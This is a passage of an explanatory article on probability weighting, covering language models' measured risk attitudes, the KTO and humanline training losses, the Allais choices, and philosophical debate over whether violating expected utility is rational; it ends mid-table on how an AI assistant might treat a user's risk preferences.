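Judging by the first two columns, GPT-5.1 weights stated probabilities almost exactly as people do, but its choices were very different from theirs. The choices of the three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of someone who always takes the higher average payoff. For people the correlation was 0.14, partly because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people depart from that rule. In the fit, the difference comes from two other parameters, which measure how consistently a chooser takes the better option among gains and among losses. GPT-5.1 is almost perfectly consistent in both, while people choose nearly at random among losses.

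Three pairs of gambles are too few to determine the curves. If a model always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff, a γ of 1 fits its choices, but so does any other curve that gives the same gamble in each pair the higher value. The fit for Olmo-3-7B-Think, another reasoning model, was again nearly perfect, with an exponent of 1.33 and a γ of 1.16, on the opposite side of 1 from GPT-5.1.

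The human estimate is just as fragile. When Ge and colleagues switched to a more standard version of prospect theory, people's estimated γ fell from 0.79 to 0.13, though the fit was about as good. That version has one parameter for loss aversion and one for consistency, but choices between losses depend only on the product of the two. Ge and colleagues suspect that the utility and weighting curves became distorted to compensate, and they advise against treating the fitted values as precise.

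### Newer models mostly calculate

Earlier results conflict even on the direction of the distortion. Yechiam and Tarabeih cite work in which models overweighted small stated chances, as people do. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that, in a gambling task, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek distorted probabilities more than people did and in the opposite direction, treating unlikely events as even less likely than they were.

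Those results now mainly describe older models. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and repeated each choice 50 times. On average, GPT-4.1 switched to the sure amount at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. GPT-5.6's average counts as risk neutral because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens, so a neutral model can switch anywhere between 9 and 10.

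Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are more neutral and more stable because they increasingly calculate each option's average payoff and choose the option with the higher average. Older models were closer to neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

But a coin toss is a poor test of probability weighting. Elena treats a 50% chance as 45.5%, so she would value this gamble at 9.1 tokens. She would turn down 9 tokens and accept 10, so the test would class her as risk neutral, although she pays $67 for a ticket worth $10 on average. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that even odds can't capture nonlinear weighting and that rare, extreme outcomes need separate tests.

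The newest models still avoid risk, especially when the stakes are high. In gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average value, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% of the average to avoid the risk when the average was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. Elena would give up 4.5% at any scale, so a fixed weighting curve with straight-line utility could explain the models' caution at $10 but not why it grows with the stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may reproduce a human pattern in their training data, or that safety training may make them more careful as the stakes rise.

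Other features of human choice are also weak in recent models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fitted prospect theory to nine models, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano. The models' choices mostly followed average payoffs, and they weighted losses 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily as gains, compared with about 2.25 times in the classic estimate for people.

### Other explanations for a fitted curve

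A language model's choices are ambiguous in the same way as racetrack bets. GPT-4.1's switch at 7.57 tokens implies a weight of 37.9% on the 50% chance if its utility is linear. If the model weights the chance correctly, the same switch implies a utility exponent of about 0.71. The coin-toss choices fit both explanations equally well.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments. For the models whose weights are public, they read the numerical score that the model gives each option just before it answers. This is an advantage over studying people, whose scores economists must infer from their choices. Every model avoided risk, but we can't tell from the scores whether this came from curved utility or from extra weight on bad outcomes, because each investment came with an average return and a standard deviation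 but no separate probabilities.

Some of the apparent preferences also depended on how the choice was presented. Moving an option to another position could change its score, and so could adding a third option that was clearly worse. In tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, Opus 5's switch point differed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were shown together or separately. The switch points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 did not change.

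Wording also affects models' choices. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) first found the probability that each model treated as equivalent to a word such as "likely", then replaced the numbers in the gambles with the matching words. The fitted parameters changed, although the words should have meant the same odds to the model. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that models' willingness to take risks depended on the kind of gain or loss a scenario described, and suggests that they learned this from human language.

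Occasional mistakes can also make a language model look as if it distorts probabilities, as careless answers can for people in experiments. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) therefore estimate preferences together with the chance of a random choice and the tendency to repeat the previous action. This reduces the risk of mistaking an error for a preference, as long as their statistical model includes the kinds of error that occur.

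Recall is harder to rule out. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with each additional toss. The average payoff is infinite, yet people typically offer only a few dollars to play. A language model that offers a few dollars may be recalling what it read about the game. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) therefore changes the rules and checks how the bid responds. For example, if the game pays nothing after ten tosses without heads, its average payoff is $10. A bid that rises to $10 suggests that the model is calculating the average, whereas a person would be more likely to lower an already small bid a little.

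### Before and after post-training

A base model has only learned to predict text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions or reason through problems. If models learned to weight probabilities as people do by imitating text, we might expect to find this weighting in base models first. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared the two stages by fitting many kinds of utility function to models' choices between randomly generated gambles. The table shows how often the best function predicted new choices, where guessing would be right half the time.

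| Model | Type | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 60.1% |

Instruction tuning made the models' choices more systematic. The base models chose too erratically for their fitted curves to mean much, and Wang and colleagues warn that earlier studies often interpreted such curves without checking how well they fit the choices. Their basic formula multiplies each utility by the stated probability, so any probability weighting would appear as curvature in the fitted utility function or as a poor fit.

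Ge and colleagues found the reverse for reasoning models, whose choices were the easiest to predict. The two studies used different models and gambles, and three pairs are much easier to fit than a large random set. Comparing versions of the same open models, Ge and colleagues concluded that training in mathematical reasoning moves a model toward choosing by average payoff. Later stages of training, including training on preferences, had no systematic effect.

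Training language models to behave well can change their risk-taking as a side effect. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured risk attitudes in 50 models and then trained some of them to be more harmless, helpful and honest. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, and the caution persisted when prompts encouraged risk-taking. The training made models more cautious overall, whereas weighting probabilities as people do would also make them more willing to take risks for unlikely gains.

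### Playing a particular person

An assistant could instead adopt the risk attitude of the person it serves. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested this with 400 invented personas and two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. When asked directly, Llama classified 44% of the male personas as risk-loving but only 4% of the female ones. When it chose between gambles and sure amounts as each persona, the difference disappeared, and the fitted exponent for gains was 1.22 for both sexes. OLMo's exponent was 1.01 for both.

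The models could label a persona without choosing gambles as that persona would. The prompts also stated each gamble's average payoff, which may have encouraged the models to use it whichever persona they were given. The fitted exponents are hard to interpret because the preprint's formula weights each prize's probability separately, so the weights may not add up to 100%. At Tversky and Kahneman's γ of 0.61, the weights on a 30% chance of $200 and a 70% chance of $100 add up to 85%. A model that valued this gamble at its $130 average would then appear to have an exponent of about 1.7. Liu and colleagues also fitted a weighting parameter, but compared the personas only on their value curves and loss aversion.

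Some newer models do change their choices when they act for a person. In the 20-token gamble, Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself and at 7.76 for a human, and Opus 5 switched at 9.10 and 7.98. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 in both cases. The models that chose more cautiously for a human seem to apply a general idea of what people are like, which would misrepresent Elena, who pays extra for longshots.

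Developers can also train a model to have a chosen risk attitude. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to match preset levels of risk aversion. In one comparison in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), training raised Gemma-4-31B's rate of risk-seeking answers on a questionnaire from 51% to 96%. Given the results for Llama's personas, however, questionnaire answers alone are weak evidence of how a model will gamble.

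### What Kahneman-Tversky Optimization borrows

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a language model on answers labeled simply as good or bad. For each answer, the method calculates how much more likely the model has become to produce it than a reference version of the same model:

r = log(probability under the model / probability under the reference)

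It then compares r with z₀, an estimate of the average r for the model's own answers, and assigns a value:

v = λ_D · s(β(r − z₀)) for a good answer

v = λ_U · s(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad answer

Here s is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry rule, s(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Training raises v, which makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The gains in v shrink as r grows. With β = 0.1 and λ_D = 1, raising a good answer's r from z₀ to z₀ + 10 increases v from 0.50 to 0.73, and raising it further to z₀ + 20 increases v only to 0.88.

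| Part of prospect theory | KTO's default loss |
|---|---|
| A reference point that separates gains from losses | Keeps it, as z₀ |
| Diminishing sensitivity to larger gains and losses | Keeps it, with a logistic curve in place of a power curve |
| Extra weight on losses | Allows it, but sets both λs to 1 |
| Probability weighting | Omits it |

Ethayarajh and colleagues left probability weighting out of KTO because people never see all the answers a model might give, or how likely each one is. They found that in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of answers.

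Replacing KTO's S-shaped curve with a straight line cut the score on one reasoning benchmark from 52.6 to 6.1. But the curve may help for reasons unrelated to human psychology. Where it is nearly flat, an example hardly affects training, so KTO largely ignores answers labeled "good" that have become very unlikely under the model. Such answers are often mislabeled, so ignoring them may improve training.

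Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that comparisons alone can't identify the values that a prospect-theory model assigns to answers. Suppose that two answers have rewards of 1 and 0. Adding 5 to both leaves the Bradley-Terry prediction unchanged, but with β at 1 and a fixed reference point of 0, the logistic values change from 0.73 and 0.50 to 0.998 and 0.993.

### Humanline and the perception of probability

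Ethayarajh later restored probability weighting in *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025). In offline training, a model learns from a fixed collection of answers, while in online training it repeatedly writes new answers, receives scores for them and updates. Online training is slower but usually works better. *Humanline* proposes that it works better partly because its samples come closer to how people perceive the model's range of answers.

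Their theory treats an answer as the outcome of a gamble, with r as its size instead of a sum of money. It assumes that people overweight extreme outcomes here as they do with money. To imitate that perception, the theory keeps each token (a word or part of one) with a probability of

(R / M)^γ

where R is the token's probability under the model divided by its probability under the reference, and M is an upper limit on R. When γ is 1, a token with R at 1% of the limit has a 1% chance of being kept. When γ is 0.61, the chance is 6%. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh prove that clipping, a step in standard online methods that limits the influence of extreme values of R, is a special case of a two-sided version of this rule.

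The practical method, humanline, is simpler than the theory. It regularly replaces the reference model with a recent version of the model being trained, and it clips R to the range 0.22 to 4.48 before calculating the loss. Developers can add both steps to existing methods, including KTO and DPO.

In instruction-following tests, Llama 3 8B's win rates against a stronger model were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high with online training as with offline training. Adding humanline to offline training eliminated this difference, and one version ran over six times faster than its online counterpart. In mathematics, a model trained with humanline, with new answers collected only once every 64 steps, solved 59.3% of the test problems, the same share as with fully online training. In Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It’s a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh notes that the Chinese coding model GLM-5 used a combination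 of online and humanline training.

These results support the method more than the psychological explanation for it. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh recommend the clipping limits because those limits performed best, not because they match a measured human curve. They also acknowledge as a limitation that nobody has shown that people distort the probabilities of a model's answers the way they distort lottery odds.

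### Why the loss need not change the gambling

Neither KTO nor humanline determines how a model values a lottery ticket. Suppose developers use KTO to train a model on questions about Elena's 1% chance of $1,000. If raters mark "$10" as good and "$67" as bad, the model will learn to price the ticket at its average payoff. If they reverse the labels, it will learn Elena's price. The loss has the same shape in both cases, so the raters' labels determine which price the model learns.

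Agents choose differently when developers apply prospect theory to the outcomes of their actions. In *Human and AI differences in decision making under risk*, Velez (2026) trained simple agents to cross a grid beside a cliff, with a 10% chance at each step that wind would push them toward the edge. An agent trained on average rewards mostly took a middle path. An agent trained on rewards transformed by prospect theory, including its probability weights, took the safest path 58% of the time. This rose to 79% when losses also counted 2.25 times as much as gains. In another grid, the average-reward agent always chose the safe option, while a prospect-theory agent gambled 28% of the time.

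Velez also tested a language model on the first grid, without any of this training. It took the safest path 70% of the time, a rate between those of the two prospect-theory agents, so a model can resemble them in one gamble even if nobody trained it to distort probabilities.

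## Is weighting probabilities a mistake?

Elena knows that her ticket has a 1% chance of winning, and she would still pay $67 for it. If she believed the chance was 6.7%, she would be wrong by her own standards, since she wants her beliefs to be true. But she has the odds right, so whether paying $67 is a mistake depends on whether a rational person has to maximize expected utility. Decision theorists have argued about that since the early 1950s, largely over a pair of choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais.

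### The Allais choices

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, gives a version with the amounts below. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble 2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

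Most people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because a 10% chance of winning is nearly as good as an 11% chance and the prize is much larger. Most also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because it guarantees a million dollars and Gamble 3 might pay nothing.

No utility function allows both preferences. Under expected utility, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

0.10 · u($5m) + 0.01 · u($0) > 0.11 · u($1m)

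Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means exactly the opposite, once we subtract the 89% chance of $1 million that both gambles offer.

The choices violate the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made an axiom of his theory. Under this principle, if two options have the same result in some event, a person's preference between them should depend only on their results when that event doesn't happen. Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12–100, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. On tickets 1–11, the choice between Gambles 3 and 4 is identical to the choice between Gambles 1 and 2.

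The independence axiom applies the same idea to stated probabilities. If someone prefers A to B, she should also prefer a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise. In Allais's example, A is a sure $1 million and B is a 10/11 chance of $5 million. He presents two choices, each between an 11% chance of A and an 11% chance of B, with C otherwise. C is nothing in the first choice and $1 million in the second.

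The intuitive case for independence is that A and C can never both happen. If the draw produces C, the choice between A and B makes no difference, and if it doesn't, C is irrelevant. Buchak replies that C affects the gamble as a whole. When C is $1 million, choosing A guarantees a fortune, but when C is nothing, neither option guarantees anything. Since the two sides disagree about whether this guarantee should matter, defenders of independence have looked for an argument that doesn't rely on intuition.

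### The money pump

Elena values every dollar equally, so she would choose the chance of $5 million in both of Allais's pairs. But she violates independence elsewhere. She prefers a sure $480 to a coin toss for $1,000, which is worth $455 to her. If we divide every chance by ten, her preference reverses, and she prefers a 5% chance of $1,000 (worth $130 to her) to a 10% chance of $480 (worth $86).

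A trader could exploit these preferences in two steps:

1. Elena owns a ticket with a 10% chance of $480. For a $20 fee, the trader swaps it for a 5% chance of $1,000, which requires success in a 10% draw and then in a coin toss. She accepts because $130 minus the fee is more than $86.
2. If the draw succeeds, Elena holds a coin toss for $1,000. The trader offers her $480 for it, less a $10 fee. She accepts because $470 is more than $455.

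She ends up with the same 10% chance of $480 that she started with, but has paid $20 if the draw fails and $30 if it succeeds. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. An expected-utility maximizer would not make both trades, because her preference between the $480 and the toss would be the same before and after the draw.

The pump works only if Elena combines the two steps into one 5% chance. If she weighted each step separately, as some racetrack bettors may do with exactas, she would value the new ticket at only $81 and refuse the first trade. But then she would pay $130 for a 5% chance in a single draw and only $81 for the same chance in two steps. A trader could buy the two-step version from her for $85 and sell her the one-step version for $125.

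If Elena does combine the steps, she can still avoid the loss by planning ahead. Under "sophisticated choice", she predicts what she will do later and treats any plan she would abandon as unavailable. She foresees that she will sell the coin toss, so the first trade would leave her with the ticket she already has, minus the fees. She values that at $64 and refuses the trade.

Sophisticated choice has a drawback too. Elena would like the 5% chance of $1,000 but can't trust herself to go through with the toss, so she would pay up to $44 to commit herself in advance. She would also pay to avoid free information. If she must choose between the two tickets before the draw, she takes the one worth $130 to her. If she can learn the result first, she foresees taking the $480, and that plan is worth only $86 to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this refusal of free information among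 the main objections to theories that reject independence.

Another reply is "resolute choice", which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended. Elena decides in advance to take the coin toss and does so, even though she would prefer the $480 if she considered only what lay ahead. She follows the plan she rated highest and loses no money to the trader. Critics ask why an earlier plan should bind her when she would now rather have something else. Elena can answer that she accepted the toss as part of a larger gamble, which still included a 90% chance of failing in the draw even though she succeeded.

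In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond published a proof that this tradeoff is general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes it, people who don't maximize expected utility will be either inconsistent over time or "non-consequentialist", which in Elena's case means letting a risk that has already passed affect her choice. The money pump therefore shows that she can't keep her preferences and stay consistent if she ignores past risks. Whether it is irrational to consider them depends on whether past risks should matter, which is close to the original disagreement about C.

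### The long run

A simpler argument is that people who maximize expected value do better in the long run. Suppose Elena buys 100 tickets like her first one, for $60 each. She pays $6,000 and on average wins one prize of $1,000. She needs at least seven wins to make a profit, and the chance of that is less than one in 10,000.

The usual reply is that many important decisions happen only once. Someone deciding whether to have a dangerous operation won't face that choice a thousand times, so she won't experience the average result. A defender of expected value can say that a lifetime contains many different gambles, and that good and bad luck across them should roughly even out. That argument works for small bets, but one very large gamble can outweigh all the others.

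The argument is also weaker for repeated bets than it looks. If Elena evaluates the 100 tickets as a single gamble, using the same rank-dependent weights, she values them at about $1,190, or $12 each, and refuses to pay $60 each. Large losses become nearly certain only if she judges each ticket on its own. Regular racetrack bettors can't claim that each race is a one-off decision, but their mistake may be in how they group their bets rather than in how they weight probabilities.

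Applying the argument to utility instead of money raises another difficulty. Many theorists now regard utility as a number constructed from a person's preferences, not a quantity of satisfaction that she accumulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that long-run arguments fell somewhat out of favor as this view spread. If utility only represents what Elena prefers, telling her that she will end up with less of it on average doesn't give her an independent reason to change her preferences.

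### Caring about more than the average

Economists could develop rank-dependent theories without claiming that people who violate independence are irrational. Quiggin's theory allows both curved utility and nonlinear weights. Menahem Yaari's 1987 "dual theory", which fits Elena exactly, keeps utility linear, so the weights alone determine a person's attitude to risk.

Buchak defended such preferences as rational in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. She compares two people who would both choose a sure $50 over a coin toss for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather have $50 for certain than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory can explain both choices only by assuming that the second $50 is worth less to them than the first, which is true only of Alice.

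Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble that pays x₂ with probability p and a worse outcome x₁ otherwise, the formula is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p) · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

The person starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p). The function r has the same mathematical role as w, and gambles with more than two outcomes get rank-dependent weights, as in Quiggin's theory. Suppose Bob's function is r(p) = p². A 50% chance then gets a weight of 25%, so the coin toss is worth $0 + 0.25 × $100, or $25, to him.

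Buchak argues that r represents Bob's policy for pursuing what he wants when he can't be sure of getting it, which is neither a belief nor a desire. Bob doesn't think the coin is more likely to land against him, and he has no special dislike of any sum of money. Two people could agree about the odds and the value of every prize, yet one might give priority to a good minimum and the other to the chance of a large win. Buchak argues that rationality doesn't require everyone to have the same policy on risk, just as it doesn't require everyone to have the same desires. She accepts that maximizing expected utility is rational and denies only that it is required, as Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*.

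Bob's weights produce the Allais choices if $5 million is worth between about 1.2 and 3 times as much to him as $1 million. A critic might object that the theory permits too much, since it also allows a person to judge every gamble only by its worst outcome. That person would refuse an almost certain million dollars if it came with a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $1.

### Objections to Buchak's theory

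Some philosophers try to reconcile the Allais choices with expected utility. They say that winning nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than just winning nothing, because it includes regret. If we count these as different outcomes, a person can choose Gambles 1 and 4 and still maximize expected utility. But with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, any choices would fit the theory.

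Richard Pettigrew proposed a systematic way to redescribe them, which Buchak considers in detail in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Each outcome gets an adjusted utility that includes its risk weight, so the probability-weighted average of these utilities equals the risk-weighted value. For example, suppose three outcomes have utilities of 3, 5 and 6 and chances of 30%, 30% and 40%. With r(p) = p², their adjusted utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and the probability-weighted average is 4.14, the same as the risk-weighted value.

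Buchak accepts the arithmetic but objects that the adjusted numbers don't correspond to anything the person wants. The best outcome now has the lowest number. The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so subtracting 3 from each original utility shouldn't matter, but the adjusted utilities then become 0, 2.2 and 1.2, and the worst outcome has the lowest number instead. In her view, the adjusted utilities combine two separate attitudes, one toward outcomes and one toward risk.

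Pettigrew also argues that expected utilities are better estimates of what a gamble will turn out to be worth. Suppose one bet gives 100 units of utility if a coin lands heads, and another gives 100 if it lands tails. An expected-utility maximizer values each at 50, and someone with r(p) = p² values each at 25. The squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second, however the coin lands. Buchak points out that this is a fault in a set of estimates and doesn't lead the person to choose an option that is worse however the coin lands. The objection also depends on treating the value of a gamble as a forecast of its payoff. Bob could forecast an average of $50 from his coin toss and still refuse to pay more than $25.

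Rachael Briggs raises a more practical problem. An expected-utility maximizer can value a small gamble once and use that number wherever the gamble appears as part of a larger one. Bob can't do this, because the weight he gives a gamble depends on everything else that might happen. On its own, his coin toss for $100 is worth $25 to him. If he instead has a 50% chance of $100 outright and a 50% chance of the coin toss, his overall chance of $100 is 75%, which he values at $56.25. If he replaced the toss with $25, he would value the whole gamble at $43.75. Within this larger gamble, the toss is worth about $41.67 to him.

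Buchak replies that such people can still simplify their decisions in natural ways, though she acknowledges that the theory has drawbacks. The problem is serious because every gamble is part of a larger one, the rest of the person's life. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that Buchak's theory applies only when each outcome describes everything that matters to the person, and that it then can't easily explain the usual Allais choices. When outcomes are described this fully, Gamble 4 no longer offers certainty, because someone with a million dollars could still fall ill or lose a job. Buchak has offered two replies, and Thoma and Weisberg dispute both.

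Briggs also denies that sophisticated choice makes these preferences rational over time, and Buchak maintains that both sophisticated and resolute choice do.

### Dominated options

Both sides usually agree that a rational person should not choose a dominated option. An option is dominated if some alternative is at least as likely to meet every standard she might set for a good outcome, and more likely to meet at least one. That requirement rules out weighting each probability separately, which made the earlier gamble on $100, $99 or $98 seem better than a sure $100.

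The effect is much larger with longshots. Suppose Elena weighted probabilities this way and could swap her $67 ticket for one that offers ten prizes, $990, $991 and so on up to $999, each with a 0.1% chance. Her overall chance of winning would be the same, and every prize would be smaller. But each 0.1% chance would get a weight of 3.0%, so she would value the second ticket at about $297. A seller could charge more just by replacing one prize with several slightly different ones.

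Rank-dependent weighting prevents this. The ten weights must add up to 6.7%, the weight on the overall 1% chance, so the second ticket is worth slightly less than $67. A gamble's value depends on the weighted chance of getting at least each amount. Replacing an outcome with a better one never lowers those chances, and w never falls as a chance rises, so the gamble's value can't fall.

This protection covers a single choice between gambles. It does not stop Elena from making both trades in the money pump, where each trade looks good by itself.

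Real people sometimes choose dominated options for reasons that rank-dependent weighting can't represent. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, give this example, with payoffs in euros:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of 30 euros. Lottery 1 has a 42% chance of 9 euros and Lottery 2 has only a 38% chance, so Lottery 1 dominates. Yet when Graham Loomes and colleagues offered 90 people a similar choice with smaller payoffs, 42% took the dominated lottery. Those people may have wanted to avoid the last column, where someone who chose Lottery 1 gets nothing and sees that Lottery 2 would have paid 30 euros.

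### Caution, boldness and the experimental curve

Buchak's defense applies better to Bob than to Elena. Bob's function r(p) = p² is convex, meaning it gets steeper as p rises, so he always gives extra weight to worse outcomes. A concave function such as r(p) = √p always gives extra weight to better ones. The curve typically found in experiments gives extra weight to both the best and the worst outcomes. The table shows how much weight each person gives to the best, middle and worst parts of a gamble with many outcomes.

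| Part of the gamble | True probability | Cautious, p² | Bold, √p | Elena, γ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 10% of outcomes | 10% | 1% | 32% | 18% |
| Middle 80% | 80% | 80% | 63% | 61% |
| Worst 10% | 10% | 19% | 5% | 21% |

Bob would pay only 10 cents for Elena's 1% chance of $1,000. His policy of protecting himself against bad results is easy to state and defend. Elena pays extra both for a small chance of a great result and to avoid a small chance of a terrible one. She might defend this by saying that the best and worst cases matter most to her. Buchak's formula allows this, because r only has to start at 0, end at 1 and never decrease. But Buchak's argument that people may choose how to balance a good minimum against a high maximum doesn't explain why someone would neglect the middling results in favor of both. If Elena's pattern comes partly from the difficulty of evaluating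 gambles, many people who show it may have no policy of favoring the extremes.

The Allais choices can't tell us which kind of weighting a person has. Buchak says that her theory fits them only if r is convex, but the condition she derives is weaker:

r(0.11) − r(0.10) < 1 − r(0.99)

The Allais choices require an extra percentage point of probability to matter less when it raises a chance from 10% to 11% than from 99% to 100%. Elena's curve also meets this condition, since the first change adds 0.9 points of weight and the second adds 4.9. Someone with her weights would make the Allais choices if $5 million were worth only 1.05 to 1.27 times as much to them as $1 million. So the choices fit both Bob's consistent caution and a curve like Elena's, which also makes people overpay for longshots.

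### Do people want to follow the axioms?

Savage made the Allais choices when Allais presented them to him in Paris in 1952. After thinking them over, he decided he had made an error and changed his answer. If most people did the same, we could say that violations of independence are mistakes by people's own standards.

Slovic and Tversky tested this in 1974. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Allais's. Those who violated the sure-thing principle then read an argument for following it, and those who followed it read Allais's argument for violating it. When they chose again, violating the principle was still the most common pattern. According to Herweg and colleagues, later experiments with real payments also found that people often stood by their violations.

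Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used a different design and reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. They define a mistake as an axiom violation that a person would not keep after understanding it. They first showed 110 people, mostly students, abstract rules in which colored circles stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, subjects decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. The rules included each axiom and its opposite, to check that people weren't simply accepting every rule. Subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries. Finally, they saw any conflict between a rule they had picked and their choices, and could change either, both or neither. Every stage could affect their pay.

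About 85% of subjects picked each axiom, and about 10% picked its opposite. Picking an axiom did not make them more likely to follow it. When subjects saw the 468 conflicts between the axioms they had picked and their lottery choices, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases and dropped the axiom in only 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes but caution against generalizing.

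The overall figure combines six axioms, and independence did worse than most of them. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the test for independence with 500 people online. The table shows the results for independence and for the rule against choosing dominated options. A few people made other changes, so the last three columns don't always add up to 100%.

| Rule | Subjects who picked it | Conflicts | Left unresolved | Changed lottery choices | Dropped the rule |
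|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 83% | 96 | 47% | 34% | 16% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 14% | 29 | 38% | 24% | 28% |
| Independence, online | 75% | 471 | 40% | 31% | 24% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 25% | 216 | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| No dominated options, laboratory | 90% | 194 | 49% | 29% | 21% |

Online participants who had picked independence were no more likely to change their lottery choices to fit it than those who had picked the opposite rule were to fit that rule. Some of the changes may therefore reflect a willingness to follow whatever rule was on the screen. People who scored above average on a test of careful reasoning also sided with independence less often than those who scored below average. They dropped the axiom in 30% of cases and changed their choices in 27%, while the below-average group dropped it in 17% and changed their choices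 in 36%.

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the obviously bad opposite rules had made the axioms look better, and that colored circles hid the reasons a person might have for violating them. They left those rules out, showed clearly how the two lotteries compared in each event, and let people revise all their choices, including those that didn't conflict with a rule. One of their four axioms, branch independence, says that if two lotteries share a payoff with the same probability, replacing that payoff with another one in both lotteries shouldn't change which lottery a person prefers. The Allais choices violate this axiom.

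Only 40% of Herweg and colleagues' 237 subjects wanted choices made for them according to branch independence, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as intentional if the subject kept it and ended up rejecting the axiom, and as a mistake if she corrected it and ended up accepting the axiom. About 70% of the violations that fit either description were intentional. But someone who never wanted the rule and didn't bother to revise anything would also count as an intentional violator. The design may also have made violations more attractive, because its lotteries gave people reason to fear regret.

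A reanalysis of Nielsen and Rehbeck's data gives another reason for caution. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) found good evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six axioms, and independence was not one of them. They suggest that people may not recognize violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. The dominance results support this explanation. Nine in ten subjects wanted to avoid dominated options, yet they left unresolved about half of the conflicts between that rule and their choices, and few of them would be likely to defend choosing a plainly worse lottery. People who keep a violation of independence may therefore have rejected the axiom, or may not have understood how it applied to their choice.

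## Should an AI acting for someone copy, correct or ask about their probability weighting?

An assistant that shops for Elena has to decide how to treat her probability weighting, even though philosophers may never agree on whether it is a mistake. Suppose the assistant can buy her usual ticket, a 1% chance of $1,000, for $40. It can also insure $1,000 of her property against a 1% risk of loss for $30. Each pays $10 on average. By Elena's weights, the ticket is worth $67 and the insurance $49, so she would buy both.

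The assistant could copy her choices. It could correct only her beliefs, using the true odds but keeping her weights. It could correct both her beliefs and her weights, multiplying each outcome's utility by its true probability. Or it could explain the odds and ask her. The table shows what each approach does for three people who would all buy both products on their own, assuming the assistant knows which kind of person it is serving.

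| Approach | Elena, who overweights odds she knows | Someone who has the odds wrong | Someone with more than the money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy choices | Buys both | Buys both | Buys both |
| Correct beliefs only | Buys both | Buys neither | Buys both |
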